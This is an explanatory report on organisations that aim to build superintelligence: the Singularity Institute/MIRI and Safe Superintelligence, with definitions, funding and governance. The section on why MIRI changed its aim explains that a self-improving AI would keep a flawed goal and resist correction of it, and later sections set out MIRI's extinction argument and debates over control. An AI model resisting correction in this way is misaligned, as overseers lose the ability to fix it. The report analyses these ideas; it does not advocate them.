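# Self-described artificial superintelligence projects: aims, organisation, funding and record

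## What a superintelligence project is and how its claims can be checked

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. Several private organisations say they aim to build one. The earliest, a charity called the Singularity Institute, was founded in 2000. Later ones include Safe Superintelligence, a company with no products; divisions of Meta and Microsoft; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is controlled by a foundation; and the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, a federation that funds itself with crypto tokens (tradable digital units recorded on a blockchain). They have little in common beyond the stated aim, and some let outsiders see far more of their work than others do.

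### AGI and superintelligence

Most of these organisations describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a step towards superintelligence. AGI is roughly an AI system that can do the full range of human mental work at human level, but each company words the definition to suit itself. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) sets several of these definitions side by side. In 2018 OpenAI wrote of autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote of AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". OpenAI's definition is stricter in that its systems must beat people rather than equal them, but looser in that it leaves out unpaid work.

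Neither company specifies which human it means. It could be the best person at each task, an average person or someone picked at random, and Fletcher and Khan point out that the choice changes what a system has to do. They also note that, on a generous reading, some models may already meet the threshold. They cite Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who has suggested that some models have reached a kind of AGI. Her reason is that Anthropic's model Claude programs about as well as the company's top engineers. Her colleague Ben Mann prefers a test that somebody could in principle run. An AI agent passes for a given job if an employer hires it without learning that it is an AI, and "transformative AI" has arrived once agents can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by the money in them.

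The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A system that only matches people in every domain doesn't meet this definition, and neither does an unbeatable chess program, because it exceeds people in only one domain. However, "greatly" has no unit of measurement and nobody has listed the domains, so a company could announce superintelligence and leave its critics arguing about the wording of the definition.

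### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the same research better. This process is supposed to take AI from the human level to far beyond it. The classic statement of the idea is a three-step argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good.

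1. Suppose there is an "ultraintelligent machine", one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities. The ultraintelligent machine is therefore better at it than people are, and could design better machines than they can.
3. The better machines can do the same in their turn. An "intelligence explosion" follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.

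The philosopher David Chalmers treats this as the basic argument for what people now often call the singularity. His paper *The Singularity* (2010) presents it as a chain of generations, each creating more intelligent machines.

The second step follows from the definition in the first, so there is little to dispute in it. The argument depends on the third, which does not follow from the other two. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is half as capable again, the next successor adds a quarter of the original level, the one after adds an eighth, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, but none ever reaches twice the ability of the first. For an explosion, the gains must not shrink too quickly from round to round, and each round must not take much longer than the last, which it might if every new design needs more chips, more electricity or slower experiments.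 Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, noted that many people have since questioned it. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) presents the growth rate of intelligence reinvested in this way as an open problem.

The first step is also a problem for anyone who wants to use the argument as a business plan, because it assumes the existence of the machine that the projects are trying to build. An earlier version, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), requires only a machine "good enough" to start designing a better one. Companies that count on self-improvement need something like this weaker premise, an AI that is useful at AI research well before it is superhuman at everything. Measurements are needed to establish whether current systems meet it and how much they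 speed up the research.

Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Vinge, 1993, *The Coming Technological Singularity*). Several of today's projects describe their goal as "safe" or "beneficial" superintelligence, which amounts to a promise that this condition will hold.

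### Which organisations count

An organisation is a superintelligence project if it is private and states in its own documents that it intends to build superintelligence. "Private" means outside government, so charities, start-ups and divisions of listed companies all qualify. "Its own documents" means charters, filings, papers, websites and press releases. Descriptions by journalists or investors are not enough.

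Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the strongest AI developers in the world, fail this test because DeepMind usually calls its goal AGI and Anthropic usually calls its goal "powerful AI". Judged by the models they have released, both are much nearer to superintelligence than most of the organisations that pass. The main weakness of sorting by declared aim is that the result depends on a company's choice of words, which it can easily change. The test is still useful because outsiders can hold an organisation to its declared aim, and because it includes small and odd projects that a ranking by capability would miss. What DeepMind and Anthropic achieve remains good evidence of what is feasible for other organisations.

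Firms that claim superintelligence in one field are a harder case because they do use the word. Harmonic, a start-up in Palo Alto, says it is building "mathematical superintelligence". It announced a $100 million round led by the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, then raised another $120 million in November 2025; Nvidia's venture arm was among the investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's NVentures backs Harmonic AI in funding round for mathematical superintelligence* (2026). The best result reported in Harmonic's *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence* is that its model, Aristotle, solved five of the six problems in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, with computer-checked proofs.

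Lila Sciences makes the same sort of claim for science, and Physical Superintelligence makes it for physics. None of the three firms is pursuing superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, because each leaves out most domains. A machine that outdoes everyone at mathematics alone is more like the chess program. Lila is the hardest of the three to exclude, because a system that outdid scientists in every science would already cover a good part of what Bostrom had in mind.

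The word has had an even looser official meaning in the United States since 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14434. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, the order takes its definition from an existing statute: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. A spam filter fits that definition. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new legal definition, which made the draft due on 28 November.

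Before the signing, Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the plan as a rebranding of AI with "an existing term of art". Usage has been uneven since. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found State and Energy Department web pages that use both terms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that Congress would reserve "SI" for models that have reached superintelligence or come close to it.

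Wiley Rein expects the new term to spread into solicitations and procurement documents, which would give companies that sell to the government a commercial reason to repeat it. To pass the test, a document from late 2026 therefore has to describe a system that far exceeds people across most fields. Using the term is not enough, particularly when it is written as two capitalised words.

### Earlier counts of AGI projects

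People have tried to list such organisations before, but as artificial general intelligence (AGI) projects. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to find every active AGI project and describe it for policy purposes. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, drew on 11 technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, two online lists, web searches and his own knowledge. He found 45 projects in 30 countries. For each project, he recorded the type of institution, whether it published its code, any military connections, the country, the stated goals, the attention to safety and the size.

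Three years later, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted 72 projects in 37 countries, up from 45 projects in the first survey. Nearly all of this 60 per cent increase came from better searching. The second survey added Crunchbase, a database of companies; GitHub, where programmers share code; and suggestions from readers of the first survey. The wider search found projects that Baum had missed, which raised the figure for 2017 from 45 to 70. Of those 70, 57 were still active in 2020 and 15 others had appeared, so the total had grown by only two.

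Both surveys rely on published information, and Fitzgerald and colleagues searched mainly in English, so they call their total a lower bound. The surveys could easily have missed projects that kept quiet or published only in another language. They also record how projects describe themselves. About half of the 72 were in private corporations, yet few named profit as a goal, and more than half said they were working for the benefit of humanity. Fitzgerald and colleagues warn against taking this at face value. They also found many projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it, and they counted these separately. Any test that relies on self-description will include some projects like these.

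The surveys' larger gap, for judging a promise, is that none of the seven attributes they coded is a date or a source of money. "Institution type" separates a university from a corporation, but it does not show who can dismiss the chief executive. These omissions mattered little in 2020, when the survey still listed OpenAI as a nonprofit and two of the four largest projects were academic efforts to simulate the brain, both in Lausanne. Since then, funding has become much more important to understanding these projects.

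### Five questions to put to a project

A superintelligence project's promise is usable if it names something the system will do that an outsider could test. An automated researcher that completes a specified kind of research project without help is closer to meeting this standard than "superintelligence that benefits humanity", which does not meet it.

A promise can be shown to have failed only if it has a date. Good made an early dated prediction when he wrote that it was more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Dates for intermediate steps are more useful than a date for the end point, because they arrive while the people who set them are still in charge.

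Voting shares, board seats and the power to appoint directors determine who controls a project, and this often differs from the impression its mission statement gives. Legal form also matters. In a public benefit corporation, a type of American company, the directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns, but they decide how to balance the two.

Another question is who funds the project. Donors, venture investors, a parent company's customers and buyers of crypto tokens want different things and will wait different lengths of time to get them. The last question is what outsiders can inspect, which limits how well anyone can answer the other four.

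Sources on these matters vary a good deal in quality. The order below is a rule of thumb.

| Evidence, strongest first | Why it ranks there | Its usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal filings, audited accounts, sworn testimony | False statements carry penalties | Says little about technology; unlisted companies file very little |
| Released models and code | Anyone can run them | Shows nothing of unreleased work |
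| Results with a repeatable check, such as a machine-checked proof | The check does not rest on trust | Covers only the task the company chose |
| Papers and technical reports | They give methods and numbers | The company decides what to publish |
| Press releases and websites | They commit the organisation in public | They are advertising |
| Interviews and executives' forecasts | They reveal intentions | They cost nothing to make |
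| Leaks and rumours | Sometimes there is nothing else | Readers can seldom check them |

The ranking of sources depends on the question. A press release is excellent evidence of what a company says it wants, which is why the test for inclusion can rely on one, but poor evidence that the product works. Harmonic's announcement makes both kinds of claim. Its model, Aristotle, writes its Olympiad proofs in Lean 4, a language in which software can verify every step, so anyone with the files can check the proofs without trusting the company. The same announcement credits the model with "eliminating hallucinations", meaning confident falsehoods. Lean can check only part of that claim. It confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Leaks can also be useful, because they can reveal what companies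 would not put in a mission statement. Fletcher and Khan report from leaked documents that OpenAI and Microsoft had defined the arrival of AGI in terms of $100 billion in profits.

A valuation is the price of a whole company, calculated from what investors paid for part of it. A post-money valuation includes the new cash, and a pre-money valuation does not. News reports often give a valuation without specifying which kind it is. Harmonic's press release on its November 2025 round gives $120 million raised at a post-money valuation of $1.45 billion, which means the company was worth $1.33 billion before the deal and the new investors hold about 8.3 per cent. Had the $1.45 billion been pre-money, the company would have been worth $1.57 billion after the deal and the new investors' share would have been about 7.6 per cent.

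In either case the company received $120 million. The rest of the $1.45 billion is inferred from the price a few buyers paid for about a twelfth of the shares. Buyers like these often get terms that ordinary shareholders lack, such as the right to be repaid first if the company is sold. When they do, applying their price to every share overstates the company's value.

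## The Singularity Institute: a charity that set out to build superintelligence

The earliest of the projects was a charity, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel and Eliezer Yudkowsky incorporated in the American state of Georgia on 27 July 2000. They wrote on its tax form that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an independent chronology. In a 2001 notice, included in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, the institute said its long-term purpose was to "directly implement" the Singularity, by which Yudkowsky meant the creation of an intelligence greater than any human one. The institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, now wants governments to stop anyone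 from creating such an intelligence.

### A program that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky had published the scheme in January 2000. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) describes a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and surpasses human intelligence by repeatedly rewriting its own code, a process called recursive self-improvement. The plan needed only Good's weaker premise, which here meant a program skilled enough at programming to start improving itself.

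Yudkowsky argued that a program worse than people at most things could still beat them at programming, because source code is its natural domain. People have brain areas specialised for sight but none for code, he argued, so "A human programmer is a blind painter". His best precedent was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that modified its own rules of thumb and produced new results in games and chip design. Yudkowsky later conceded in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) that Lenat's results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated.

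In the first version of the plan, volunteers would write an open-source AI architecture, supported by a new programming language called Flare. Companies would use the architecture to make software more cheaply and improve it for their own profit. The charity would then pay for a final project to build the seed and run it on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky wrote in January that a true mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. By September, after the institute was founded, he had dropped the volunteers and companies from the plan. He now thought a private team might build the seed in three stages, with fewer resources.

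The 2002 paper describes such a mind as having five layers, from lowest to highest: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A sensory modality is a specialised system for perceiving one kind of material, such as sight in people. Thoughts combine concepts, and deliberation uses a series of thoughts to work towards solving a problem. Evolution built most of the human brain before general intelligence existed. A seed AI would start with a crude form of all five layers, so that even a feeble general intelligence could help to build the rest.

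Yudkowsky also argued against looking for a single principle of intelligence, a habit he called "physics envy", and he counted neural networks among the tools that were not enough by themselves. The field's later history is evidence against him on this point, since today's most capable models are neural networks that companies improved largely by training them with far more data and computing power. He was more accurate about programming, since AI that writes software has become a large industry, though it uses different techniques from those he proposed.

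Yudkowsky set a deadline of 2010 for the plan and said that 2005 would be better, because he wanted to finish before nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of atoms) produced weapons that could wipe out humanity. In 2001 he also made a forecast, guessing that the last stage of the seed AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

The institute did not build a seed AI by any of those dates. Its engineering output was mostly documents. Yudkowsky announced one of them in *SITE* (2000), a mailing-list post, writing that "The theory of general intelligence has arrived". Work on Flare formally started in July 2001, and the institute cancelled it in 2003. In 2008 the institute helped found OpenCog, an open-source AI project under its research director, Ben Goertzel. He later became a founder of the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. OpenCog produced software,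 but it was far from a program that could rewrite itself into a superintelligence.

### What donations could and could not buy

As a charity, the institute had no shareholders, and donors who disliked its direction could only stop giving. Yudkowsky expected it to employ one or two full-time developers at first, and a couple of dozen people once it had a major sponsor. Recruitment was slow, and in 2003 he was still asking for programmers and an executive director. The institute appointed Tyler Emerson as executive director in 2004.

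He also expected most of the money to come from a few rich people in Silicon Valley, and it roughly did. Rice's timeline lists small sums for the years when the institute still meant to build superintelligence. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched donations up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06 and then joined the institute's board of advisers. Five years later Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched donations up to $125,000. In 2009 the institute discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, about as much as the matching money offered in one of these campaigns.

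The institute received much larger gifts after it stopped trying to build superintelligence. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, awarded it $3.75 million in 2017 and, in 2020, $7.7 million over two years. In 2021 one donor gave cryptocurrency worth $15.6 million, on condition that the institute spend no more than $2.5 million of it a year. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave another $4.4 million.

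Funding on this scale can pay researchers to work on theory for years without producing a product, but it can't pay for the computing that large models need. The 2020 grant came to about $3.9 million a year. Harmonic raised $120 million in a single round in 2025, enough to cover that amount for about 31 years. The shortage looked tolerable under Yudkowsky's design, which was supposed to rely mostly on clever code. Even so, his plan called for large-scale funding at the end to rent the supercomputers.

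Donors had no sales figures or share price to judge the work by. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique that questioned whether the institute could produce measurable results. He later co-founded Open Philanthropy, which became one of the institute's largest funders. Being a charity also allowed the institute to abandon its founding aim without destroying anyone's investment, which mattered more in the end. A company whose investors have paid for superintelligence would find that much harder.

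### Why the aim changed

The plan of 2000 treated AI as a way to protect people from the dangers of nanotechnology. The seed AI would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next", so the programmers had little need to set its goals in advance. Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. If so, its builders have to get its goals right, and because the program would improve itself, they probably have to do so before it starts running.

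Suppose a program's only goal is to prove as many theorems as possible, and it is comparing two possible rewrites of itself. One would double its speed and keep the goal. The other would make it ten times faster but change the goal to solving crosswords. The program rates each rewrite by how many theorems it predicts will be proved as a result. The crossword version would prove none, so the program picks the slower one. Each later version chooses the same way, so ability grows while the goal stays the same, including any mistake in it. Correcting a mistake later may be difficult, because the correction is also a rewrite that scores badly by the existing goal.

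The argument assumes that the program has a definite goal and can predict accurately what each rewrite will do. A program that predicted badly might change its goals by accident, and there is no reason to expect accidental changes to be improvements.

At first this changed only the specification. The institute still planned to build the seed, but as a "Friendly AI" with goals designed to be benevolent. It later retreated from building, and Rice's timeline records the change in its official wording.

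| Period | Stated mission | Place of building in it |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a friendly, self-improving AI | The whole purpose |
| From 2007 | Develop safe, stable, self-modifying AGI | Still the purpose, with safety first in the list |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI and foster a research community | Theory comes first |
| From 2013 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact | Only "as necessary" |

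In January 2013, just after selling its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It turned to the mathematics of how an AI system could reason and make decisions reliably. In December 2020 Malo Bourgon, then its chief operating officer, reported that research begun in 2017 was progressing more slowly than expected. Meanwhile, companies were rapidly improving large language models.

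The argument about goals only implies that nobody should start a self-improving system before solving the problem of its goals. MIRI's present position also requires that the problem is still unsolved and that other people are close to building the system anyway. Yudkowsky reversed his view of regulation. In 2000 he wanted supporters to resist attempts to regulate AI and to evade any rules that passed. In March 2023 he called in *Time* for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Since 2024 MIRI's public communication has aimed to stop the development of frontier models everywhere.

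### The case against building it

MIRI now objects to the aim that all these projects share, whoever pursues it. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones, that building such a system would be lethal, and that governments can still prevent this if they act aggressively enough. They conclude that the expected outcome of building superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods" is human extinction.

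The first point has the best evidence. Bensinger and colleagues note that in the board game Go, AI took about a year to go from losing every match against the weakest professionals to winning every match against the strongest. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, which let a program practise against itself millions of times, and few human activities are like that. The argument depends more on the claim about wrong goals, which is harder to test because the system does not exist yet. The conclusion also holds only if better methods of control do not arrive in time. Someone who expects them to arrive can accept all the reasoning and still want to build superintelligence, and a company that promises "safe" superintelligence is making roughly that bet.

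A similar demand reached a much wider public on 22 October 2025, when Bloomberg Law published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, had organised a joint declaration. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in".

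More than 800 public figures signed at the start, Engadget reported in *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban*. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon, a former aide to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did an AI adviser to the Pope and several evangelical leaders. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day. The total is now 71,390, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

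The campaign's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's website now dates to March 2026, also reports a national poll. It found that 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported the present unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, restated the second figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Tegmark counted everyone who gave another answer, or no answer, as an opponent of a race. The 64 per cent figure is better to quote, though the campaign released that poll itself.

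Politicians have since taken up the idea. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that by September 2026 there were bills to ban superintelligent AI in both the United States and Britain. Later that month, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the AI race. Aguirre (2026) welcomed this in *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response, but asked for "practical solutions". Meta's AI chief and OpenAI's leaders have called for limits of their own.

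### Replies to the Statement

One reply is that a ban would not work. In *Una declaración sobre la superinteligencia en tono «pasivo-agresivo»*, the Spanish blogger Alvy (2025) compared it to banning rain in Galicia, a very wet part of Spain. Russell gave a more serious version ten years before signing the Statement, in an interview quoted in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018). He said that nuclear regulation deals with objects and materials, while AI regulation would have to deal with software that nobody could yet describe.

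Regulating chips instead of software avoids some of this difficulty, because the largest training runs need data centres that inspectors can find. In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. He added that governments would have to keep lowering it, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Enforcement would therefore become harder every year, and it would need the agreement of every country with enough chips to exceed the ceiling.

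The Statement's conditions may also be impossible to meet. Scientists can't test a superintelligence that nobody is allowed to build, and they disagree about whether results from weaker systems would carry over. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, had already argued that disputes over whether AGI will transform society rest more on different views of the history of technology than on facts about the machines. If disputes about safety are similar, further research may never produce a consensus. Russell says that the Statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is a fair description of the intention, but if developers can never satisfy the conditions, the temporary prohibition would be permanent in practice.

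Delay can also do harm. Yudkowsky argued this himself in 2000, when he wanted superintelligence quickly because he expected another technology to destroy humanity first. The nanotechnological weapons he feared have not appeared, which weakens that example, but the same reasoning applies to diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Hardin answers that controllable tools for specific problems can deliver the benefits. But many of today's most useful systems are general-purpose models, so legislators would have to decide which systems count as tools and which as early superintelligences. The campaign has used two definitions of superintelligence. The Statement's preamble describes systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release says "most", which would make the prohibition apply sooner.

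Seven years before the Statement, the ecologist Pueyo criticised the reasoning behind Friendly AI, which treats superintelligence as a technical problem of choosing the right goals. Pueyo asked what would happen if engineers solved that problem in an economy of lightly regulated, competing firms. Firms that keep more of their earnings grow faster, so competition would favour automated firms that paid as little as possible to workers, owners and governments. These firms would eventually pursue growth for its own sake, although no programmer had chosen that goal. This thought experiment makes strong assumptions, including that governments barely interfere. But if it is even partly right, a superintelligence that scientists agreed was controllable could still be bad for nearly everyone. Of the Statement's two conditions, only public buy-in bears on this risk, and the signatories do not specify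 who would measure that buy-in or how.

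## Safe Superintelligence Inc.: one goal, no products

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is an American company that plans to build a superintelligence and to sell nothing until it has one. Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy announced it on 19 June 2024. Like the Singularity Institute in its "Friendly AI" years, SSI aims both to build superintelligence and to make it safe. But SSI is funded by investors, from whom it has raised billions of dollars.

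Much of that money is a bet on Sutskever. He worked with Geoffrey Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky on AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the present boom in neural networks, and later became OpenAI's chief scientist. In November 2023 he joined three other board members in firing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but publicly expressed regret within days. He left in May 2024. His co-founders were Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Gross, a former AI executive at Apple, according to Hetzner's *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (2024).

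### The straight shot

SSI's founders described the company in its founding statement as a "straight-shot SSI lab, with one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". A straight shot means developing superintelligence without first releasing a series of other models. Most AI companies do release such a series, selling access to each model and using the income to help pay for the next. The founders also wrote that they would treat safety and capability as technical problems to solve together, and would raise capability as fast as possible "while making sure our safety always remains ahead".

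SSI's funding is supposed to let it pursue its one goal without selling products. A company that sells models has to support customers and keep up with rivals, which takes researchers and computing power away from longer-term work. SSI has no customers or release dates, so it can spend nearly everything on research. It can do this only while the money lasts, and shareholders can be impatient too. Some of SSI's investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

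When SSI launched, Hetzner noted that the founders had not explained how they would earn investors a return, or whether they would cap investors' profits as OpenAI then did. Seventeen months later, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how SSI would make money. Sutskever replied that the company was concentrating on research and that the answer "will reveal itself".

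The founding statement doesn't define superintelligence or set a date for achieving it, so outsiders can't tell whether SSI is getting closer. They can check that the company has kept its promise to release no lesser products.

### Staff, control and Meta's bid

SSI has about 50 employees, split between Palo Alto, California, and Tel Aviv. Globes reported more than 50 in August 2026. A month earlier, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 counted only 33 on LinkedIn (*Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？*, 2026), but employees of a secretive company may well leave it off their profiles.

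In the first half of 2025, Meta tried to buy the company. Sutskever told Patel that SSI was raising money at a $32 billion valuation when Meta made its offer, and that he "said no". He added that Gross "in some sense said yes" and was the only person to leave SSI for Meta. According to CTech, an Israeli business news site, Meta hired Gross and his investment partner, Nat Friedman, after the bid failed.

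Gross, the chief executive, left on 29 June 2025, and Sutskever took over the post, with Levy as president. In a message to employees and investors, posted on SSI's *Updates* (2025), Sutskever wrote: "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do." He sounded less certain that November, when he told Patel that he had some promising ideas and wanted to find out whether they were right.

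The failed bid is also the best public evidence of who controls SSI. Sutskever described the refusal as his own decision, which suggests either that he holds enough votes to block a sale or that the other shareholders defer to him. The technical staff also report to him, so he would probably make the decision if SSI ever had to choose between safety and speed.

### Three rounds of funding

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Main investors | How firm the figures are |
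|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | NFDG, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel | SSI announced the amount; the valuation comes from press reports |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks, Lightspeed, Andreessen Horowitz, Alphabet, Nvidia | Press reports, consistent with what Sutskever said later |
| July 2026 | $5 billion | Not disclosed | Nvidia | Both companies confirm an investment; the amount comes from unnamed sources |

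Part of the first $1 billion came from NFDG, a partnership run by Friedman and Gross, one of SSI's founders. That round valued SSI at $5 billion, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2025, Fortune cited a Bloomberg report that SSI was raising more than $1 billion at a valuation of over $30 billion. SSI raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, including $500 million from the venture firm Greenoaks, according to a Financial Times report quoted by OODA Loop. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reports that Alphabet, which owns Google, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, also took part.

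If both valuations are post-money, the first group of investors got 20 per cent of SSI for $1 billion, and seven months later the second group got 6.25 per cent for $2 billion. SSI released nothing between the two rounds. Sutskever told the Financial Times that the team had "identified a new mountain to climb", but the company had said little else about its method.

SSI's largest investment came from Nvidia. On 27 July 2026, the two companies jointly announced that Nvidia had invested in SSI and would give it access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI hardware (NVIDIA, 2026). They did not disclose the amount, but a person briefed on the deal told the Reuters reporter Seetharaman that it was $5 billion. Other sources told Seetharaman that the companies had reached the agreement within weeks. Globes expects Nvidia to recover its money through SSI's chip purchases, which would make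 the deal vendor financing, where a supplier funds its own customer.

SSI posted that the money would let it "10x our compute in the next 12 months" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Neither SSI nor Nvidia has said how much compute SSI had before, so outsiders can't tell how much a tenfold increase would be. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates that SSI will have about 0.25 gigawatts in 2028 (*When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, 2026).

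News reports of the deal repeated the $32 billion valuation, but that figure dates from April 2025. If the company was worth that much before the investment, $5 billion would have bought about 13.5 per cent of it. Nvidia may have invested at a very different valuation.

### Why the totals disagree

The three rounds add up to $8 billion, which is FutureSearch's total. Other sources give a figure of $7 billion from PitchBook, a database of private companies, but disagree about whether it includes Nvidia's investment. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives it as the amount raised so far and lists Nvidia among the backers. 智东西 says it is the total before Nvidia's investment, in which case SSI would now have raised $12 billion. CTech has put the total before Nvidia's investment at more than $3 billion in *Nvidia makes major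 investment in Ilya Sutskever’s $32 billion AI startup* and at around $7 billion in another report on the same deal.

The most likely cause is a mistake about the second round. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Co-Founder’s Firm Value Jumps Sixfold After $6 Billion Funding Round* gave a figure of $6 billion for April 2025 and attributed it to the Financial Times, but the text that OODA Loop quotes supports $2 billion. Adding $6 billion to the first $1 billion gives $7 billion. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that SSI had raised $3 billion, and he was in a position to know. Unless the company then raised another $4 billion in secret, $8 billion is the better total, though more than half of it depends on unnamed sources.

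### Sutskever's technical argument

Sutskever gave his fullest public account of SSI's thinking in the interview with Patel, published on 25 November 2025. He started from the puzzle that language models do very well on hard tests yet make mistakes no competent person would. In his example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the programmer points this out, the model brings back the first bug.

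Sutskever thinks the way companies train models is partly to blame. They first pre-train a model on an enormous amount of text. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. He suspects that researchers often choose tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on. He compares the resulting model to a more extreme version of a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best at it. Another student does well after only 100 hours. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career, because whatever made that student good also helps with other work.

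Researchers call this carrying-over "generalisation", and Sutskever considers its weakness in current models the fundamental problem. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever accepts that evolution explains a lot of this, since our ancestors needed good eyesight and movement for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn algebra and programming from few examples, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better method of learning, and that a machine could have it too. He adds that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case the method might take a lot of computation to copy.

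One ingredient may be a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. A model working on a long problem may take thousands of steps before the grader scores its answer, and without a value function it learns nothing until then. A value function could let it recognise after a thousand steps that its approach was hopeless and learn from that immediately, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. But Sutskever says this would only make learning faster. He has opinions about the deeper principle but would not discuss them, because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely".

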